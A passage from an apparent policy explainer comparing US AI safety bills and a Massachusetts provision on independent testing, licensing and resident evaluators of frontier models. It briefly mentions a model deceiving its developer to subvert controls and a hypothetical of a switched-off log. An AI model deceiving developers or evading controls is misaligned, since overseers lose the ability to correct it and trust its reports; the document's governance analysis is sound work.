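|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main control | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before releasing an advanced model |
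| Limits on the pace of development | CAISI could require them | No direct provision | No direct provision |
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and one Republican | One Democrat | One Democrat |
| Status | Discussion draft | Revised text, while the July version was last recorded in committee | Introduced on 3 December |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the resident inspector. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and before release, which would cover the period Apollo worries about most. CAISI could require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, so ignoring a reviewer's warning could become expensive. Violations would carry civil penalties, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release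 Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The MONITOR Act would change who bears the burden of proof. Officials who only have the power to block a release must show that a model is dangerous, and at Davis-Besse the NRC prepared a shutdown order and then settled for a compromise. Under a licensing system, a model can't be released until someone approves it, so doubt delays the release. But licensing would also pressure an understaffed agency to approve models quickly or to delegate, as the FAA did. And a requirement for approval before release might not cover a model that a company only uses internally. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff, the bill's sponsor, had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas (Schiff, 2026).

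*The FRONTIER Act* is the least prescriptive of the three. In its July text (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), an assessment means judging whether a company's safety framework, governance and risk monitoring are adequate. This resembles the FAA's oversight of Boeing's systems, and it has the same weakness if reviewers focus on procedures and never get to know the model or the engineers. The July text would have let the government issue emergency orders after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It also made it a reportable incident for a model to deceive its developer to subvert controls, but only if the deception happened outside planned tests and showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The company in the hypothetical could have argued that a switched-off log did not qualify.

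That version gave most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates the post in a single line among its definitions, although the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules. The July version would also have stopped states from passing new laws on auditing frontier developers. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but it has lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, at least for now. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

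Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. That delay is long enough for four 16-week training runs, one after another.

Massachusetts could act sooner. Its Senate voted in July to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk, as Mendelsohn explained in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The provision is part of a much larger economic development bill, and the House version leaves it out. Negotiators from the two chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July, and the provision will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 5 January.
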